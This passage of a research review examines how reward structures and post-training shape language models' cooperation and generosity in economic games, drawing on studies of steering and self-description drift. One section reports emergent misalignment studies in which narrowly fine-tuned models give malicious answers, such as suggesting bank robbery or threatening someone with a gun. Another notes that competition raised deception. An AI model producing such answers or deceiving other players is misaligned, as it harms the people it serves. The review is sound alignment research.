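Forecasts of repayment can also depend on how the investor is described. Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, one of their 20 models, what share a trustee would return to investors described as warm or cold, and as competent or incompetent. Its forecast was 18% for a cold, incompetent investor and 45% for a warm, competent one. Warmth alone raised the forecast by 16 percentage points, while competence alone raised it by less than 2.

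A single number therefore summarizes GPT-4.1's predictions poorly. The distributions elicited from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each had two peaks, so their averages may be repayment levels that the models seldom predict.

Yan and colleagues also looked for a link between post-training and how closely models' forecasts matched human behaviour. Models whose answers scored as riskier on a safety benchmark had closer matches (a correlation of −0.58 between risk and distance from the human distribution). If that result is real, training for safety may move a model's expectations away from those typical of people. But the same distance was not significantly correlated with the other two measures tested, how well a model followed instructions and how much people preferred its answers.

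### Differences between developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. An index of trust ranged from 0.03 to 0.66.

The models were much more alike in competitive games such as auctions, where an index of competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38. Affonso suggests that models learn strategic competence from similar pretraining text and acquire different attitudes to cooperation in post-training. The games may also explain part of this difference. In a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no strategy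 that is best against every partner, so equally competent players can behave very differently.

The cooperation rates also depend on the opponents. The study tested 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, against each other, while nine more advanced models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after an opponent had defected. At those rates, a model would cooperate about 71% of the time with opponents that cooperated 75% of the time, but only about 40% with opponents that cooperated 40% of the time. Anthropic's smaller Haiku models cooperated 39% and 40% of the time, so the gap between them and the company's larger models could be mostly due to the difference in opponents.

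The gap between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 is much too large for that explanation. Even after an opponent had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time.

Changes between versions were also large among models that faced the same opponents. OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini), while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 56.8% (Gemini 3). Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of cooperation, but the ranges within OpenAI and Google are so wide that knowing the developer helps little in predicting how much its next model will cooperate. When he compared the models' written reasoning, only Anthropic's formed a distinct group.

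The last round helps distinguish a disposition to cooperate from cooperation as a strategy for earning more. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% through the ninth, but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. This pattern fits a player protecting its future income. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Protecting future income doesn't explain that cooperation, although Affonso notes that the model may simply not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

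Cooperation carried over to some other games but not all. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the total in the ultimatum game, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. But in bargaining games where each side demands a share, models that frequently cooperated did not demand less than the others. A developer that wants a fair negotiator therefore cannot rely on a high cooperation score.

### Does reasoning make models less generous?

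Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that models trained to reason at length before answering gave less than models without that training. This matters for comparisons of reward because developers usually train such models with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers. A less generous reasoning model might have learned selfishness from its reward, or it might work out more often that defecting earns more.

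The pattern is much less clear in the 2026 comparisons. Affonso tested two models with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% to 40% of the time in both versions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with extended reasoning and 28.5% without. But the versions without extended reasoning still wrote out some reasoning before choosing, which may have reduced the difference. Both models date from 2025, and the study included no newer model in both versions.

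Comparisons between different models give mixed evidence on whether reasoning models are less generous and cooperative. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, made the lowest ultimatum offers and seldom cooperated. But the distilled DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, offered more than Gemma 3. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both capable of long reasoning, cooperated in most rounds.

Training on mathematics had equally mixed effects in the model families that Liu and colleagues tested. DeepSeekMath's contributions fell steeply just after this training, but Nemotron-Cascade's five-game average rose by about one point after its mathematics stage. Reasoning may make some models less generous, but not reliably.

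### Why the reward can't be isolated

Two successive versions of a model differ in more than the reward used to train them. The later version has also trained longer and on new prompts, and may have learned a new answer format. Models from different developers also differ in size, pretraining data and hidden instructions. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's constitutional method, which trains a model to follow written principles, may explain why its models resemble each other, but he acknowledges his data can't establish the cause.

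In self-play, replacing a model with its later version also replaces its partners, so a small change in the model can look like a large one. For example, if the new version retaliates slightly more often, two copies may end up defecting constantly. The tests with fixed records avoid this problem but measure only one decision at a time.

As far as developers have disclosed, none of this post-training was designed as a multi-agent game. When a human rater prefers one answer to another, or a program checks a mathematical proof, the reward does not depend on what any other player earns. It therefore does not fit the categories of shared, individual or zero-sum reward in a game, which Piche and colleagues and Liao and colleagues could set directly. A rater may prefer an answer that sounds fair, but this rewards the wording, not the outcome for another player.

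Imitation-stage models are public for all seven families, so an experimenter could still run a controlled experiment by training copies of one model under each reward structure and another copy on arithmetic as a control. The control would be essential because DeepSeekMath's contributions fell by 32 points during a final stage that involved no games with other players.

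## Tests of whether the disposition was already in the model

Comparing two versions of a model can show that its behaviour changed, but not whether the earlier version could already behave that way. If training only brings out an existing tendency, the earlier version should contain something that produces the behaviour in more than one game when researchers activate it. Researchers can look for it in an open-weight model by intervening on the network itself.

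### Steering a model towards generosity

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. To steer the model, researchers run it on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. The result is a direction, and they add a multiple of it while the model answers a new prompt:

steered activations = ordinary activations + α × direction

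A positive α pushes the model towards the first prompt's behaviour and a negative α towards the second's, without changing the model's weights. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which uses steering to change how models play, traces the method to Activation Addition, a 2023 technique.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, built a direction for altruism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model to divide $100 with another player and described it as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% when described as generous, 22.1% when described as selfish, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word, so the direction mostly separates the model's ordinary sharing from selfishness.

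To find out which activations mattered, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They kept 2,048 features that distinguished generous from selfish prompts across several sums and wordings. They then ran the generous prompt but gave some of these features the values they had under the selfish one. Replacing the values of the features most associated with reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, while doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen unclassified features lowered it by 0.6. The reasoning-related features therefore influence the choice.

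The researchers combined the most relevant features into one steering direction and applied it unchanged to other games. As an investor in the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. Positive steering also raised public goods contributions, ultimatum offers and the smallest offer the model would accept. It hardly changed the answers to three short arithmetic puzzles, so the steering doesn't simply make the model give larger numbers.

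### What the games have in common

These results are good evidence that the model's choices in different games depend partly on the same internal features. But the features may not represent concern for the other player. A responder that values the proposer's earnings should accept lower offers, but the steered responder demanded more. Inequality aversion could explain both the higher offers and the higher demands.

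A simpler explanation is that the direction represents a preference for even splits. Some of the features promote words such as "split" and "equal", and others promote "zero" and "minimal". Every game prompt asked for a single number, and positive steering raised that number in every game. One arithmetic puzzle counts slightly against this explanation, because its tempting wrong answer is half of a number in the question and steering didn't make the model choose it. A better check would be to ask the model how much it would keep. If the direction represents generosity, positive steering should lower that number.

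A model can also use the same features in different games and still choose inconsistently. Without steering, Llama gave away nearly half its money when giving earned it nothing, but sent only a sixth when the money would triple and the other player might return some. No fixed weight on the other player's money produces both choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested only the investor's role, so we don't know whether steering along this direction would make a trustee return more.

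*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found clearer limits to steering when it applied a direction from the Prisoner's Dilemma to three other games. Stronger steering was correlated with more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma (+0.93) but less stag hunting in the Stag Hunt (−0.82), according to the reported figures. If α has the same meaning in both games, the steering that made the model cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma made it play safe in the Stag Hunt. In Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, only very strong steering had an effect. Steering had no effect in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game in which cooperation is impossible.

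The experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues shows that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already contains the means of becoming more or less generous, but it does not show what training does. The model had already been through post-training, and they did not look for the direction in the version from before post-training. They also did not train the model on any game, and training with a given reward structure might not make use of those means.

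Kumar and colleagues come slightly closer to connecting the two. They took directions for emotions from the original Qwen3-32B and used them to steer the copies they had trained on documents about AI users. Steering changed how much those copies sent in the trust game, and stronger steering changed it more. Features that existed before the training could therefore still influence trust after it, though the training may have worked in some other way.

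### Narrow training with broad effects

A study of a different behaviour gives better evidence about training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. A similar result in games would be a model that was trained to win a zero-sum game and then also gave less in a dictator game.

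In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and several other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a copy of GPT-4o trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four subjects, and it became increasingly misaligned on unrelated questions. The reward was only a number for each answer, whereas imitation gives a model whole answers to copy and so could pass on a bad character more directly. The researchers therefore suggest that broad misalignment is easy for a model to learn, perhaps because the model already represents it.

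The researchers also repeated the training on a version of o3-mini without safety training, and it became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. When they trained GPT-4o by imitation, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. If so, the same zero-sum reward could make one language model ruthless and leave another fairly generous, depending on their earlier training, and an experiment with only one starting model could not detect this difference.

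Wang and colleagues looked for existing features by training a sparse autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They then compared the model's features before and after training on bad answers. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they call a toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the copies trained on bad answers.

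This is strong evidence that narrow training can work by strengthening something the model already had. However, the feature analysis covers copies of GPT-4o trained by imitation, not the o3-mini models trained with rewards. The evidence for the o3-mini models comes from their written reasoning. Some described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona, and those rewarded for bad advice mentioned such alternative personas much more often than those rewarded for good advice.

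The broad change was also easy to reverse. After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code, training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training it on 120 examples of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%. A disposition that appears in many settings may therefore not last through the next round of training.

### How common the effect is

Emergent misalignment is much less reliable in other models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, to write insecure code. They trained another copy of each on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of further training. They then tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the model would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on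 secure code completed that sentence by ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code threatened the person with a gun.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both training runs. Three other models did so in only one. The increase in misalignment tended to be greater in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67.

On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment. Reckless medical advice, however, made all 12 models more misaligned, usually well before they had learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to the overlap between the medical advice and a test that also covers harm and safety.

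*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) makes a similar argument and rejects the idea that training switches on an evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the trained model's answers tended to be more evil when the test prompt was closer to the training data in the original model's activations (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil answers). The paper also found no single direction for misalignment that works across differently trained models. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that the same features controlled several misaligned copies of GPT-4o, though those copies all came from one model.

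Both accounts leave a large role for the starting model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recorded how Qwen models represented each test question before the narrow training. These representations predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in the alignment scores of the models' answers after training. The training data also mattered, since the same model gave worse answers to the same questions after training on some datasets than on others.

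### Would selfish play spread in the same way?

These experiments make it plausible that a narrow reward could change a model's fairness and trust in other settings, but they tested what models wrote, not how they divided money. The insecure code and bad medical advice used in training also harm someone who has asked for help, whereas a player who claims every coin in a zero-sum game is only following the rules. A model may not connect this with bad character. Lying to another player is closer to the harmful examples. *Moloch's Bargain* found that competition often increased deception, but it tested models on the same kind of task used in training.

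If a habit spreads more to situations that resemble the training data, a model trained to betray partners in a repeated trust game should change most in other trust games and less in a dictator game described in ordinary words. Researchers could test this by measuring, before training, how similarly the model represents the training game and each test game. If training then changed the model less in the less similar games, the changes would look more like ordinary generalisation from similar examples than a new social character.

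Model size is also a problem. Most of the language models trained on games have 4 to 8 billion parameters, while the smallest open model that has consistently shown emergent misalignment after training on insecure code has 235 billion. Reinforcement learning on games may not follow the same pattern, but finding no broad change in a small model would be weak evidence about a large one.

### One game in forty descriptions

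Even a large change in a test score may reflect the test's wording. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven economic games, changing the story and style but keeping the payoff rules the same. They used some of the descriptions to fit a formula that predicts a model's choice from the amounts at stake. They then tested this formula on a description they had left out and compared it with a formula fitted to that description alone.

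Their measure of the gap is 0 if the two formulas produce the same pattern of predictions and choices, and 1 if the patterns don't overlap. The table gives the average gap for four models, and how it changed when the models reasoned in writing before choosing:

| Game | Average gap | Change with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.525 | −0.044 |
| Dictator | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Ultimatum | 0.480 | +0.093 |
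| Public goods | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Two-player payoff tables | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Guessing what others will guess | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.052 | −0.048 |

Behaviour was least consistent in the games about fairness and trust. Written reasoning helped most where the payoffs were set out in a table, but it made behaviour in the ultimatum game depend more on the description. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can amplify whatever story about fairness a description brings to mind. They also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, but only on the last three games listed in the table, so its good results may not extend to games about sharing money.

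The gaps exaggerate how much behaviour changed, because they are a worst case over all possible ways of scoring the model and because sorting predictions into bins can make a small difference count as a complete mismatch. Adding the description as a predictor of choices explained an additional 7.6% of the variation on average without written reasoning and 3.4% with it. Effects in the social games may be larger than these averages. Still, the wording seems to matter less than a gap of 0.525 implies, though it could easily hide a small effect of training.

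Scores can also change when the prompt stays the same. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) found that a commercial model's giving rate rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name did not change. The direction of most effects was more stable; for example, a report about the current partner still reduced giving. Unless researchers hold the weights themselves, they may therefore find a difference between two models tested weeks apart that is unrelated to how those models were trained.

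### Drift during play

A model's behavior can also change during a game, so a score from the first round can make it look more human than it is. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eight of eleven models began a public goods game with contributions close to those of people, but by the last round none were still close. Human contributions usually decline during the game, and ten of the models did not reproduce this decline.

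Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, measured how models described themselves before and after a game. Three copies of a model talked and played five rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken, where each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way. The researchers gave the model yes-or-no questions about its character before and after play. In some games, one of the other two players had instructions to be benevolent and the other to win by any means, including lies. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model gave the answer that matches each trait:

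| Model | Agreeableness, ordinary partners | Agreeableness, mixed partners | Machiavellianism, ordinary partners | Machiavellianism, mixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −17 | −32 | +6 | +36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +14 | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Llama and DeepSeek became more antisocial, especially after playing with a malicious partner, while Qwen became less Machiavellian and gpt-oss hardly changed on either trait. These changes came from the conversation, without any training, so a new conversation would remove them.

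The instructions probably account for some of the drift. They described even the ordinary players as competitive, and the player with the highest score won, which made the contest close to zero-sum whatever the payoffs. One version also threatened to shut down the player who came last. When the researchers repeated the instructions during play, Llama's agreeableness fell by 46 points instead of 32. Chang and colleagues argue that the instructions leave out the model's good traits, but repeating the instructions also repeated the cue to compete. When the researchers added statements that the model had agreed with before the game, its agreeableness fell by only 6 points.

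An experimenter who tests a model right after a competitive game in the same conversation could easily mistake this drift for an effect of training. The questionnaire also records only the model's self-descriptions, and a model that gives more Machiavellian answers may still repay an investor.

### When a game score counts as a disposition

A difference between copies trained under different reward structures counts as a disposition only if it persists in held-out games, across wordings and with strangers. Based on the steering and drift experiments, some wordings should also make the smaller number the generous answer, and each test should take place in a new conversation.

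The test is whether the copies still differ after meeting the same partner. They don't need to give the same amount every time, since a fair-minded player may reasonably stop sharing with a partner who cheats.

Suppose a copy trained under shared reward returns more than one trained under zero-sum reward in 30 out of 40 descriptions. If each description were an independent coin toss, the shared-reward copy would return more in at least 30 of them about once in 900 attempts. But descriptions of one game are not independent, and the result concerns only those two copies. A more convincing test would be to train eight copies under each reward structure and average each copy's results over all the descriptions. Chance alone would rank all eight shared-reward copies above all eight zero-sum copies once in 12,870 attempts.

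Finding out where such a disposition came from would take a further test, similar to the one Wang and colleagues used on their misaligned models. Researchers would find a direction for generosity in the model before any training on games, then cancel each trained copy's shift along it. If the copies then behaved alike in new games, training had probably strengthened or weakened something that was already there. If they still differed, the test would not settle the question, because training might have created something new or used an existing direction that the researchers had not found.
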